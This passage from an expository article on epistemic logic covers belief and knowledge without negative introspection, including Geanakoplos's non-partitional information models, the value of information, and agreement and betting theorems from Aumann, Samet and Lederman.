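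These complexity results measure the work of someone using the logic to reason about the agent, not work done by the agent, who computes nothing in the model. But by necessitation she believes every theorem of the logic that describes her. If she had to work out which formulas are theorems, she would face a PSPACE-complete problem in KD4, but a problem in coNP in KD45. The logic of her beliefs is richer without negative introspection because her beliefs about her beliefs no longer reduce to her beliefs about the world.

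Achilleos calls a formula *complete* if, for every formula built from the same basic sentences, it implies either that formula or its negation. Deciding whether a description of an agent is complete is as hard as deciding whether a formula is a theorem, so it too is harder for KD4 than for KD45. In KD, which lacks axiom 4, no consistent finite description of an agent's beliefs about p is complete, because it always leaves open some further beliefs about her beliefs.

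Checking whether a formula is true in a given finite model takes polynomial time whatever the logic. The added difficulty arises when one has only a description of the agent and wants to know what follows from it. So KD4 is a reasonable choice for an agent who reasons perfectly but does not notice some gaps in her beliefs, though a poor one for an agent who is short of time or memory. In *Avoiding Omnidoxasticity in Logics of Belief*, O'Hara, Reichgelt and Shadbolt (1995) raise the general difficulty for artificial intelligence that a finite system cannot be the ideal believer these logics describe, whatever it can know about itself. They propose to start from that finiteness when modelling fallible belief, which means changing the principles that KD4 and KD45 share.

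## An agent who does not notice that nothing happened

Economists have a very small model of an agent who reasons well but overlooks a gap in her knowledge. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) introduces it with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog did nothing in the night. Holmes treats the dog's silence as a clue, while Dr Watson gives it no thought. Geanakoplos suspects that most people who make economic decisions are more like Watson.

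Suppose the ozone layer is either disintegrating (state a) or not (state b), and that a disintegrating ozone layer would emit gamma rays. In state a, the rays surprise scientists, who investigate and work out the cause. In state b, there are no rays, but the scientists had not thought to look for any, so they don't notice the absence and remain unsure which state they are in. The sets of states they consider possible are therefore P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a, b}.

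This is the three-world model from the first section with w removed, where b corresponds to u and a to v. As before, truth and positive introspection hold, and negative introspection fails at b, because she does not know there that the ozone layer is disintegrating but considers world a possible, and in world a she does know it. Since none of her beliefs can be false, Geanakoplos calls them knowledge.

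### The inference she misses

At b she could reason as follows: "If the ozone layer were disintegrating, I would have found gamma rays and I would know about it. I don't know about it, so it isn't disintegrating." In general, she could keep only the states in which her possibility set would be the same as it is now:

P̂(ω) = {ω′ : P(ω′) = P(ω)}

In the ozone example, this gives P̂(a) = {a} and P̂(b) = {b}. The result is a partition for any P, because having the same possibility set is an equivalence relation. Hammond (1996), in *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions?*, adds that if P satisfies truth, each P̂(ω) lies inside P(ω). Each state then belongs to its own possibility set, so any state with the same possibility set as ω is in P(ω), and the inference never brings back a state the agent had ruled out.

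To draw this inference, she must know what she would know in every other state, and she must recognise which possibility set she has now. Hammond discusses a case where the second requirement is too strong. A coffee drinker tastes cups from a row of 401, each slightly sweeter than the last, and cannot tell neighbouring cups apart. If each cup's possibility set contains that cup and its neighbours, no two cups have the same set, so the inference would let him identify the exact cup by taste. Hammond fixes this by describing a state by how sweet the coffee tastes as well as how much sugar it contains. The drinker knows how sweet it tastes, so the possibility sets form a partition again.

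The second requirement can also fail in the two-state model even when the agent is not careless. Das's *Externalism and the value of information* gives an example in which someone is about to look at a wall that is either red or white under red light. If the wall is red, she sees that it is red and so knows that it is. If it is white, it still looks red to her, and she knows no more than she did before. The possibility sets have the same shape as in the ozone example. But when the wall is white, she cannot infer that it is white from the fact that she does not know it is red, because she cannot tell that she does not know this.

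### Other readings of the two states

Geanakoplos gives several other interpretations of the same model. Someone whose favourite horse is racing may take in the news that it is winning but be unable to face the news that it is losing. Someone may remember a day when something interesting happened but forget a day when nothing did. People may also take a message at face value. A worker told to produce 100 widgets could infer a lot about the boss's mood and the state of the industry, but usually just makes the widgets.

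In another reading, a is the state where a proposition is true and the agent has proved it, and b is the state where it is false. If she finds no proof, she does not know that it is false. Geanakoplos reports Hyun Song Shin's suggestion that truth and positive introspection are the only properties one can expect of knowledge that an agent derives from axioms.

This reading is less convincing than the others. Not having a proof is normally good evidence of falsehood only if every truth of the relevant kind gets proved. If some truths go unproved, we should add a third state, c, where the proposition is true but the agent has no proof. If she notices that she has no proof, her possibility set is {b, c} at both b and c, which gives a partition. She still doesn't know whether the proposition is true, but she knows that she doesn't know. Negative introspection fails only if she considers it possible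 that she has a proof when she has none, and failing to find a proof does not by itself make her consider that possible.

### When more information cannot hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent whose information forms a partition can expect to do at least as well by gathering free information before she chooses as by choosing without it. The information lets her choose an action for each smaller cell instead of one for a whole cell of the partition, and she can still choose the same action in all of them.

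Geanakoplos asks when this remains true without a partition. The agent has a prior probability π(ω) for each state and a payoff u(x, ω) for each action x in each state. Her plan must satisfy two conditions:

1. She takes the same action in any two states where she has the same possibility set.
2. At ω she chooses the action x with the highest total of u(x, ω′)π(ω′) over the states ω′ in P(ω).

The theorem concerns three properties of P:

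- *Nondeluded*: P is reflexive, so ω is always in P(ω).
- *Knowing that you know*: P is transitive, so if ω′ is in P(ω), then P(ω′) ⊆ P(ω).
- *Nested*: if two possibility sets overlap, one of them contains the other.

Suppose P has all three properties and Q is any partition such that P(ω) ⊆ Q(ω) in every state, so that the agent with P always knows at least as much as an agent with Q. Then her average payoff is at least as high as the other agent's, whatever the prior, the actions and the payoffs. If P lacks any of the properties, she does worse for some choice of Q, prior, actions and payoffs.

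The proof of the first half is by induction on the number of states.

1. Let S be the set of states where she rules nothing out. If S contains every state, she has no information and there is nothing to prove.
2. Otherwise, let L be the largest possibility set that leaves out some state. By transitivity, at every state in L she considers only states in L possible.
3. Take any state ω outside both S and L. She cannot consider a state in S possible there, since by transitivity she would then rule nothing out. If she considered a state in L possible, then by nestedness P(ω) would either lie inside L or contain L. It cannot lie inside L, because ω is in P(ω) but not in L. It cannot contain L either, because it would then be larger than L.
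4. So L and the remaining states form two separate problems, each with fewer states than the original. By the induction hypothesis, she does at least as well in each as she would with the coarser information.
5. If S is not empty, the only partition coarser than P has a single cell. In S she has the same information as an agent with that partition and, apart from ties, chooses the same action. ∎

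### Three bets

Geanakoplos illustrates the theorem with three bets. In each, the agent may bet or decline, and declining pays 0. A bet's "apparent value" is what she expects to win, given the states she considers possible.

| Example | State | Considers possible | Prior | Bet pays | Apparent value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | a | a, b | 2/7 | −1 | 1/5 | bets |
| 2.1 | b | b | 3/7 | 1 | 1 | bets |
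| 2.1 | c | b, c | 2/7 | −1 | 1/5 | bets |
| 2.2 | a | a, b, c | 1/3 | −2 | −1/3 | declines |
| 2.2 | b | b, c | 1/3 | −2 | 1/2 | bets |
| 2.2 | c | a, b, c | 1/3 | 3 | −1/3 | declines |
| 2.3 | a | a | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | bets |
| 2.3 | b | a, b | 1/2 | −2 | −1/2 | declines |

In Example 2.1, P satisfies truth and positive introspection but is not nested, since {a, b} and {b, c} overlap only at b. The agent always bets, and her average result is −2/7 + 3/7 − 2/7 = −1/7, so anyone who takes the other side wins 1/7 on average. An agent with no information would calculate this and decline. The informed agent makes the mistake of betting because b, the only winning state, belongs to all three possibility sets, while each losing state belongs to only one, so the bet looks favorable in every state.

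The sets in Example 2.2 are nested, but positive introspection fails. At b the agent considers c possible, and at c she considers a possible, but at b she rules a out. She bets only at b, where she loses 2, so she loses 2/3 on average. An uninformed agent would again decline the bet.

Example 2.3 uses the ozone model, which has all three properties. The agent bets at a and declines at b, and gains 1/2 on average, while an uninformed agent would decline and gain nothing. Negative introspection fails in all three examples, so its failure alone does not make information harmful.

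The theorem compares her with someone who knows less, so her mistake can still lower her average payoff. Suppose the ozone bet paid 2 at a and −1 at b. She would bet at b as well as at a, and her average would be 1/2, the same as the uninformed agent's. If she had drawn the missing inference, she would bet only at a and average 1.

These examples also help prove the second half of the theorem. If P satisfies truth and positive introspection but is not nested, we can find three states related as in Example 2.1 and give all the others probability zero. If positive introspection fails, we can use three states related roughly as in Example 2.2, but we need a larger loss at a, such as −10, to cover every case. If truth fails, we can use a bet that loses heavily in a state the agent wrongly rules out and wins a little everywhere else.

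Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, points out that a rational agent arguably gives positive probability to every state she leaves open, and that Geanakoplos's proof doesn't cover such priors. The examples can be adjusted by giving the other states very small probabilities. The agent strictly prefers one action at each of the three states, so she still makes the same choices there and still loses on average.

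### How plausible is nestedness?

Geanakoplos explains nestedness in terms of memory. Suppose an agent receives two reports, each good (G) or bad (B), which gives the states GG, GB, BG and BB. If she remembers only good reports, she remembers the first report at GB and the second at BG. Her possibility sets at those states are {GG, GB} and {GG, BG}, which are not nested because they overlap and neither contains the other. Possibility sets are nested for another agent, who remembers both reports at GG and BB because the pattern is simple, only the first report at GB, and nothing at BG.

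The second agent always remembers the reports in order, though she sometimes gets further down the list. Geanakoplos proves that we can describe any nondeluded and nested P in this way, by splitting states where necessary. An agent who ignores bad news can therefore be safe from harmful information, provided that what she ignores fits such a fixed order.

Dorst, in *Evidence*, reached the same class of frames independently by asking how someone can rely on her evidence while unsure what it supports. Dorst notes that no axiom about what she is sure of corresponds to nestedness. Splitting b in Example 2.1 into two copies, one visible from a and the other from c, shows why. The sets become nested, but every sentence built from the basic sentences and the knowledge operator keeps its truth value. KD4 with truth added therefore cannot distinguish an agent who may be made worse off by information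 from one who cannot.

Dorst also considers an objection to nestedness involving two paintings. The agent can tell when a painting is real, but when it is fake, she cannot rule out that it is real. So if only the first or only the second is real, she leaves open that both are. The possibility sets in these two cases share the state where both paintings are real, but neither set contains the other.

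Dorst replies that this model gives the agent conflicting conditional beliefs. When only the first painting is real, the agent is sure that if they are not both real, the real one is the first. She also leaves open that both are real, so Dorst argues that this conditional must be true in the state where both are real. The same reasoning about the second painting makes the opposite conditional true in that state. But when both are real, the agent knows it, so she would be sure of both conditionals. To avoid this, Dorst splits the state where both are real according to which painting the agent more securely knows to be real.

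The reply depends on a disputed theory of conditionals, and it seems odd that two equally good views of two paintings should have to differ in firmness. Das argues that nestedness fails for the same reason as negative introspection. Our senses sometimes mislead us without any sign, and two of them can do so independently.

For the red wall alone, suppose the agent is 99% confident that it is red, and a bet pays $100 if it is red and loses $10,000 if it is not. Before looking, she expects to lose $1 on the bet, so she declines. After looking, she bets only if the wall is red and gains $99 on average, so her nested information helps her.

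Now suppose the wall may also be made of sandalwood, which she can tell by smell unless someone has put sandalwood perfume on ordinary wood. She is 99% confident that the wall has each property, and the two properties are independent. A bet pays $100 if the wall is both red and sandalwood, and loses $5,000 otherwise. Before entering the room, she expects to lose $1.49 on the bet, so she declines. After entering, she bets if the wall has both properties. She also bets if it has exactly one, because she knows about that one and remains 99% confident of the other. She declines only when it has neither. Her average result is 0.9801 × $100 − 0.0198 × $5,000, a loss of 99 cents, so she would have done better to stay out of the room and decline the bet.

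Das's later paper gives a version in which she knows beforehand that the wall has at least one of the properties. The three remaining states are related as in Example 2.1. She starts 99% confident that the wall has both properties, and whatever the wall is like, her confidence rises to either about 99.5% or 100%. Das calls such an inquiry biased, and proves that every biased inquiry is harmful in some decision problem. Example 2.1 is biased towards b in the same way, since the probability of b rises from 3/7 to either 3/5 or 1. An inquiry can also be harmful without being biased in this sense. In the version with all four states, her confidence stays the same if the wall has neither property, but she still loses on average.

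### Taking information at face value

The decision rule assumes that the agent updates her prior on P(ω) alone, without asking why she has that information or what its absence would have meant. Geanakoplos shows that she behaves exactly like an agent whose information is a partition but whose prior is wrong. In the ozone example, the correct prior gives 1/2 to disintegration with gamma rays and 1/2 to no disintegration without them. An agent who draws every inference but wrongly gives 1/3 to each of these cases and 1/3 to disintegration without gamma rays makes the same choices. So we cannot tell from an agent's choices alone whether she misses an inference or has a mistaken prior. Geanakoplos prefers possibility sets because they explain how the mistake might have arisen.

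The assumption that she updates in this way needs more defence than it usually gets. *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets (Extended Abstract)* (2019) quotes a complaint that there are "essentially no results that justify stapling traditional frameworks together with non-partitions". One difficulty is that the agent's average probability after updating can differ from her prior, which cannot happen with a partition. In the ozone model, she starts with probability 1/2 for a and ends with 1 at a and 1/2 at b, an average of 3/4.

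The rule also assumes that she learns nothing from her own choices. In Example 2.3 she declines at b, where she considers a possible, but she would bet at a. If she noticed that she was declining, she could work out that the state is b. Geanakoplos says that an agent "knows what he is doing" if he would take the same action in every state he considers possible. Watson meets this condition if hearing the dog bark would not have changed his decision. The agent in Example 2.1 also meets it, but this does not protect her, because she always bets and so learns nothing about the state from her choice.

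Geanakoplos applies the same idea to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows that the Sirens are dangerous. On this interpretation, their song makes him forget the warning but leaves him as purposeful as before. Beautiful singing is nearly always worth hearing, so he struggles to get closer. He notices the ropes but never asks how he came to be tied up. If he had, he would have realized that something was wrong.

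### Players who cannot tell that they are uninformed

A recent logic of games has the same one-way structure, but the player makes no mistake in processing a signal. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) models what players know about one another's strategies. Each state specifies everyone's strategy, the history of play, and an *information perspective*, a list of who is informed of whose strategy. The list can also include higher-order entries, for example that Ann knows Bob is informed of her strategy.

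Bob considers another state possible when it meets these conditions:

- The strategies he is informed of, including his own, are the same in both states.
- The history of play looks the same to him.
- The other state's list contains everything he knows about who is informed.
- In each state, the history fits the strategies he is informed of there.

The third condition allows the other state's list to be longer, but the list must include everything Bob knows. Suppose Ann can move left, which makes p true, or right, which makes p false, and her strategy is to move left. If Bob is informed of her strategy, he knows that p will be true after her move. If he isn't informed, he doesn't know this, but he considers possible a state where he is informed and does know it. He therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know, so negative introspection fails. An informed Bob, however, never considers it possible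 that he is uninformed. Being informed corresponds to state a in the ozone model, and being uninformed to state b.

Positive introspection is valid because the conditions carry over from step to step. If each list keeps what Bob knew at the previous step, the last list keeps what he knew at the start. Truth needs two further assumptions. The list must be accurate, meaning that anything a player knows about who is informed, according to the list, is true, and the history must fit the strategies the player is informed of.

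Negative introspection fails because of how Sierra Miranda and Studer define the relation. Bob's list has entries only for what he has been told. If the third condition required Bob's own information to be the same in both states, the relation would also be symmetric wherever the history fits what he has been told, and negative introspection would hold. That would often be more realistic, since people can usually tell whether someone has told them a strategy. Sierra Miranda and Studer also prove that negative introspection holds under their own definition when all strategies are common knowledge, because the list then contains every possible entry and no state can have a longer one.

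Their main example of learning from silence is the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In a simplified round, if Bob has no card of rank 1, Ann tells him so. Otherwise she gives Carol a hint about Carol's card. When Ann gives Carol the hint, Bob can infer that he has a 1, because Ann would have told him if he did not. But he can infer this only if he knows Ann's strategy, just as the scientists could learn from the absence of gamma rays only if they knew when to expect them. Ann also needs to know that Bob knows her strategy, or she cannot be sure that he will understand.

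## Agreement, betting and equilibrium without the axiom

Two people who start with the same probabilities may come to disagree because they learn different things. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two such people have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event, those probabilities are equal. The proof assumes that each person's information forms a partition, which implies negative introspection. Economists have since worked out how much of this theorem, and of similar results about betting and games, holds for agents like the scientists in the ozone example.

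### Where the proof needs a partition

Agents have a *common prior* if, in every state, each agent's probabilities come from updating the same distribution μ on the states she considers possible. An event E is *self-evident* to an agent if she believes it whenever it occurs, which means that P(ω) ⊆ E for every state ω in E. It is *public* if it is self-evident to everyone. If beliefs cannot be false, an event is common knowledge in a state exactly when it includes a public event that occurs in that state.

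Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives the event A probability q and Bob gives it probability r.

1. Then some public event E occurs, and in every state in E Ann's probability for A is q and Bob's is r.
2. Since Ann's information is a partition, E divides into disjoint cells. In each cell C, μ(A ∩ C) = qμ(C).
3. Adding up the cells gives μ(A ∩ E) = qμ(E), so q is the probability of A given E.
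4. By the same argument, r is also the probability of A given E, so q = r. ∎

The partition matters in step 2. If Ann's possibility sets overlapped, adding them up would count some states more than once.

Ann and Bob can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In an example of Aumann's, four states are equally likely and the event A occurs in states 1 and 4. Ann's information cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. In state 1 Ann gives A probability 1/2, Bob gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But Bob considers state 3 possible, and in that state Ann would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1, so their probabilities are not common knowledge.

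People can reach common knowledge by repeatedly announcing their probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob initially consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it a few times in private. Ann gets three heads and a tail, so she gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of landing heads. Bob gets one head and three tails, so he gives it 1/3. Announcing these figures may not settle the matter, because neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, and a single toss could have produced either figure. They revise their figures and announce them again, and by the theorem this continues until the figures are equal.

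In practice, people who respect each other's opinions often go on disagreeing. Aumann considers whether this is evidence against common priors. The economist John Harsanyi had defended common priors on the ground that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thinks the evidence is inconclusive, since people may also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested that one such error is disregarding unpleasant information. An agent who does that may have overlapping possibility sets, so the proof no longer applies to her.

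### Agreement with truth and positive introspection

Samet (1990) proved in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* that truth and positive introspection are enough for the theorem. With finitely many states, the idea is to replace Ann's overlapping sets with disjoint ones. Suppose again that her probability for A is q throughout a public event E.

1. Sort the states in E into classes, so that two states are in the same class if Ann has the same possibility set in both.
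2. By truth and positive introspection, each possibility set consists of the class of states where she has that set, together with any classes where she has a smaller set inside it.
3. If a possibility set contains no smaller one, it is a single class, and A has probability q given that class. For a larger set, A has probability q given the whole set and given each of the classes already dealt with. Subtracting those classes leaves probability q for the one that remains.
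4. The classes are disjoint and make up E, so they can replace the cells in Aumann's proof. ∎

If Ann drew the inferences she misses, these classes would be her cells, and she would still give A probability q. Missing those inferences therefore cannot make her disagree with Bob.

When there are infinitely many states, Samet also assumes that everything an agent knows in a state follows from finitely many things she knows there. Samet also drops the truth axiom, but then requires that every agent always considers some state possible and that the common prior gives probability zero to states where someone has a false belief.

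Samet defends keeping positive introspection without negative introspection by appealing to a limit on how complex a proposition an agent can handle. The argument assumes that "Ann knows p" is at least as complex as p, and that a negation is at least as complex as what it negates. If p is too complex for Ann to know, then "Ann does not know p" is also too complex, so negative introspection fails. Positive introspection can survive if "Ann knows that she knows p" is no more complex than "Ann knows p". Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, doubt that failures of this kind matter for decisions. Samet's argument does at least explain why positive introspection might hold when negative introspection fails, which a general appeal to limited ability does not.

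### Balancedness and the three grades of condition

Geanakoplos looked for the weakest conditions that would prevent disagreement and betting. One of them, *balancedness*, generalises the step where Aumann adds up the cells. P is balanced with respect to an event E if we can give each possibility set a weight such that, for every state, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1 if the state is in E and 0 otherwise. P is balanced if this is possible for every self-evident event, and *positively balanced* if it is possible without negative weights. Every partition is positively balanced, because we can give weight 1 to the cells inside E and 0 to the rest.

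The possibility sets in Example 2.1 are P(a) = {a, b}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {b, c}. Let E be the event containing all three states. Only {a, b} contains a and only {b, c} contains c, so each of these sets must have weight 1. Both contain b, which gives b a total of 2, so {b} must have weight −1 to bring that total down to 1.

| State | Weight from {a, b} | Weight from {b, c} | Weight from {b} | Total |
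|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The other non-empty self-evident events are {b}, {a, b} and {b, c}. Each is a possibility set, so we can give it weight 1 and the other possibility sets weight 0. P is therefore balanced but not positively balanced.

Geanakoplos states three results, each of which also assumes truth. *Speculation* here means betting or trading only because of differences in information.

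| Condition, in addition to truth | What it is meant to rule out |
|---|---|
| Balanced | Common knowledge of unequal probabilities |
| Positively balanced | Speculation when everyone's actions are common knowledge |
| Nested, with positive introspection | Speculation in any equilibrium |

The conditions become stronger down the table, but none requires negative introspection. Truth and positive introspection together imply balancedness, and truth and nestedness together imply positive balancedness.

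A bet from Dekel and Gul shows why betting needs a stronger condition than agreement. Ann has the possibility sets in the example above, Bob has no information, and the three states are equally likely. Bob pays Ann $7 in state b, and she pays him $5 in a or c. Ann expects to win $7 at b and $1 at a or c, so she always accepts. Bob expects to win $1, so he always accepts too. It is common knowledge that both accept, but Ann loses $1 on average.

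They still cannot agree to disagree about what the bet is worth. If Ann's expected winnings were the same number k in every state, the bet would have to pay k at b, and therefore also at a and c, so Bob would calculate the same k. But knowing that Ann accepts shows only that her expectation is at least zero, and such inequalities cannot be subtracted from one another as equations can. A bet can therefore be favourable given {a, b} and given {b} but unfavourable given a alone.

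If actions need not be common knowledge, positive balancedness is not enough either. In Example 2.2, where positive introspection fails, the agent bets only at b, where she loses 2. Her only non-empty self-evident event is the set of all states, which is one of her possibility sets, so P is positively balanced. An opponent with no information can offer her the bet in every state, because he knows she will accept only when he wins. These plans form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player expects to gain by changing only her own plan. But at b the opponent does not know that she is accepting.

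The strongest condition rules this out. Under this condition, the last section's theorem about free information implies that each player does at least as well in equilibrium as she would by always declining. When the bet cannot give everyone at least that much, everyone must decline. Geanakoplos uses the same condition to extend Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page's result that agents with a common prior must have equal opinions even if only the sum of their opinions is common knowledge.

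### Lederman's counterexample

Truth and balancedness do not prevent disagreement. Lederman's *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives a counterexample with five equally likely states, where F is the event that the state is 1 or 3.

| State | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible | Ann's probability for F | Bob's probability for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
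| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 2/5 | 0 |

Both agents always consider the actual state possible, so truth holds. Bob's information is a partition. The event {1, 2, 3} is public, so when it occurs it is common knowledge that Ann gives F probability 1/2 and Bob gives it 2/3.

Ann's possibility sets are nevertheless balanced. Her non-empty self-evident events are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and the set of all five states. All except {1, 2, 3} are also possibility sets of hers, and we can balance {1, 2, 3} by giving the set of all five states weight 1 and {4, 5} weight −1.

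Those weights do not help the proof, because Geanakoplos adds up only possibility sets inside the public event, where Ann's probability for F is constant. The definition of balancedness also allows sets from outside it. In the example, neither of the sets with non-zero weight lies inside {1, 2, 3}, and her probabilities for F given those sets are 2/5 and 0, not 1/2. If we may use only {1, 2} and {2, 3}, both weights must be 1 for states 1 and 3 to total 1, but then state 2 totals 2. In Example 2.1 we could correct the same double counting with the set {b}, but here Ann has no possibility set {2}.

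The mistake does not affect the results about agents with positive introspection, because Samet's proof covers them. It does not affect positive balancedness either. If no weight is negative and the weights at each state outside E add up to 0, no set with a positive weight can include a state outside E.

Adam Brandenburger, Eddie Dekel and Geanakoplos had already used a narrower definition in 1992, which allows only possibility sets inside E. This definition works when truth holds, but Lederman shows that it can fail without truth. If we change the example so that Ann considers only 1, 2 and 3 possible in state 5, we can then balance {1, 2, 3} by giving that set weight 1, although she has it only in state 5, outside the event. She and Bob still disagree in states 1, 2 and 3, because nothing has changed there.

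Lederman's repaired condition, *local balancedness*, allows only the possibility sets that the agent has in some state in E. Suppose that Ann's probability for F is k throughout a public event E. Then μ(F ∩ C) = kμ(C) for each possibility set C that she has there. Multiplying these equations by the weights and adding them counts every state in E exactly once, so μ(F ∩ E) = kμ(E). The same holds for Bob, so their probabilities for F are equal. The argument does not assume that the agents' beliefs are true, and a more general definition of local balancedness extends it to infinitely many states.

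Local balancedness is hard to interpret. Geanakoplos read the weights as measures of how closely the agent scrutinises each possibility, with every world receiving equal scrutiny in total. Lederman replies with a model in which the agent considers only the central world possible when at that world, and considers both the actual world and the central one possible when at any of eight others. The model is locally balanced, with weight 1 on each of the eight pairs and −7 on the central world alone, but the agent considers the central world possible at nine worlds and each of the others at only one. Lederman also proves that no modal logic of the usual kind picks out the locally balanced models, so adding an axiom to KD4 cannot capture the condition.

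### Agreement when beliefs may be false

An agent can be locally balanced even if she always rules out the true state. Suppose that in states 1 and 2 she considers only 3 and 4 possible, and in 3 and 4 she considers only 1 and 2 possible. Giving {1, 2} and {3, 4} weight 1 each balances the event containing all four states. If the states are equally likely, she always gives {1, 3} probability 1/2, as someone with no information would.

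This agent also lacks positive introspection. If she had it, her false beliefs would violate a condition of Lederman's theorem, which requires local balancedness for every self-evident part of the event in question. Suppose an agent has positive introspection but at ω does not consider ω possible. The event consisting of ω and the states in P(ω) is self-evident, but none of her possibility sets at those states contains ω, so no weights can balance it. A KD4 or KD45 agent therefore meets the condition only where her beliefs are true. The theorem does extend to some agents with false beliefs, but not to the mistaken agents that the usual belief logics describe.

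Negative introspection does not guarantee agreement once beliefs can be false. In a two-state example of Lederman's, Ann always considers only state 2 possible, and Bob always considers only state 1 possible. Both agents' beliefs satisfy KD45, and both get their probabilities by updating a uniform prior on what they consider possible. It is common belief that Ann gives state 2 probability 1 and Bob gives it probability 0.

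Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring proved an agreement theorem for finite KD45 models in 1999 using a different definition of a common prior, in which the prior is updated on the event that the agent has the beliefs she has. Ann has the same beliefs in both states, so by this rule she would have to keep her prior probabilities. She is certain of state 2 and Bob is certain of state 1, so no common prior fits both. Lederman objects that agents should update on their information, not on the fact that they have it. Under the rule, the prior must also give probability zero to every state where someone has a false belief, even though the models allow such states. This is Samet's condition again.

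### A game where the equilibrium result fails

Suppose a mediator picks a combination of actions at random from a known distribution and tells each player only her own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can expect to gain by doing something else when the others do as they are told. In 1987 Aumann proved that if fully introspective players have a common prior, and the game and their rationality are common knowledge, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.

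Lederman shows that this can fail when truth and positive introspection hold. Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Down | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

There are three equally likely states. Ann always knows which one is actual.

| State | Bob considers possible | Ann plays | Bob plays | Bob's expected payoff from left | Bob's expected payoff from right |
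|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | up | left | 3/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | down | left | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | up | left | 3/2 | 1 |

Ann is rational in every state because she gets 3 from either action when Bob plays left. Bob is rational in every state because left has the higher expected payoff. Since all this is true in all three states, it is common knowledge.

The players choose up and left with probability 2/3, and down and left with probability 1/3. A mediator using this distribution would always tell Bob to play left, so Bob would learn nothing from the instruction. He would expect a payoff of 1/3 × 3 = 1 from left and 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 from right, so he would switch to right. The distribution is therefore not a correlated equilibrium.

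Bob's possibility sets have the same shape as those in Example 2.1, so they are locally balanced but not positively balanced. He and Ann cannot agree to disagree. But state 2 has a prior probability of 1/3, and Bob gives it a probability of at least 1/2 in every state. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos showed that a form of positive balancedness restores the equilibrium result. Without negative weights, a player's probabilities given only her own action are an average of the probabilities she has in the states where she takes it, so an action that is best in each of those states is also best on average. Lederman extends their result to false beliefs. Lederman also proves a result that allows negative weights, provided that a player has the same beliefs about the others' actions whenever she takes the same action.

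### Uncertainty about one's own probabilities

These models matter more if rational people can fail to know their own beliefs, and Lederman argues that they can. People often do not know what they want for dinner, and investors need a good deal of experience to learn how much risk they can tolerate. Learning one's own preferences takes time and effort, and it can be rational not to learn them if the knowledge is not worth that time and effort. The same applies to probabilities if they depend on which bets a person would accept. Most people could not say exactly what odds they would accept for a bet on a candidate in an election.

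Lederman applies this to the claim that there was a banking crisis in 2008, and is unsure whether a model of Lederman's beliefs should give it probability 1 or only a very high probability. If the probability is below 1, Lederman is not certain of the claim but is not certain of being uncertain, so negative introspection fails. If it is 1, Lederman is certain of the claim but not certain of being certain, so positive introspection fails. This is a good reason to doubt both principles, but it doesn't support adopting KD4, which drops negative introspection and keeps positive introspection.

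Lederman reports that a person can satisfy Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for rational preference and still be uncertain of her own beliefs. Someone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if she had definite probabilities. Morris (1996), in *The logic of belief and belief change*, extended Savage's approach to relate logical properties of belief to properties of preferences. In this framework, as Dekel and Gul explain, a person's preferences may differ from state to state, and in each state she believes whatever her preferences there treat as certain. Morris's further axioms rule out such uncertainty about one's own beliefs, but Morris found them unpersuasive as norms. So even someone who accepts Savage's account of rational choice needs a separate argument for introspection.

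### The weaker logics or the common prior?

Lederman sees the failures as a problem for analyses that rely on a common prior, and for the common prior assumption itself. Dekel and Gul discuss a result that supports this view. If players may have different priors, the same actions are compatible with common knowledge of rationality whether or not possibility sets form a partition. These are the actions that remain after repeatedly removing any that are always worse than some alternative. Lederman also proves conditions for Nash equilibrium that rely on players' beliefs about one another's beliefs, payoffs and rationality, without assuming a common prior or any introspection.

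Dekel and Gul instead question the models without partitions. They are the ones who complained, in the passage quoted in the last section, about "stapling" these models onto traditional frameworks. In these models, each player misunderstands her own information but has a prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and correctly understands everyone else's information. Dekel and Gul also repeat Drew Fudenberg's doubt that players could learn enough to reach an equilibrium without also learning how their own information works. Jurors who ignore a defendant's decision not to testify may violate negative introspection in court, but that does not mean we should model them the same way elsewhere.

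These are good objections to some economic applications, but they do not show that the weaker logics are wrong. KD4 contains no probabilities, and even with truth added it does not require anyone to update a prior on P(ω). Bob's beliefs in the game are consistent, true and positively introspective. The trouble comes from also assuming that he derives his probabilities in each state from a prior he shares with Ann, even though his information makes state 2 look too likely on average.

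Harsanyi's argument does not justify that assumption. Even if people with the same information should have the same probabilities, it does not follow that people who process information differently should have probabilities that fit a single prior in this way. The results therefore count more against combining a common prior with updating at face value than against giving up negative introspection. If we keep the common prior and drop axiom 5, we still have the agreement theorem as long as truth and positive introspection hold and there are finitely many states. But we can no longer assume that the agents will refuse to bet against each other or that their play will be a correlated equilibrium.

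## Must a rational agent be able to tell what she does not believe?

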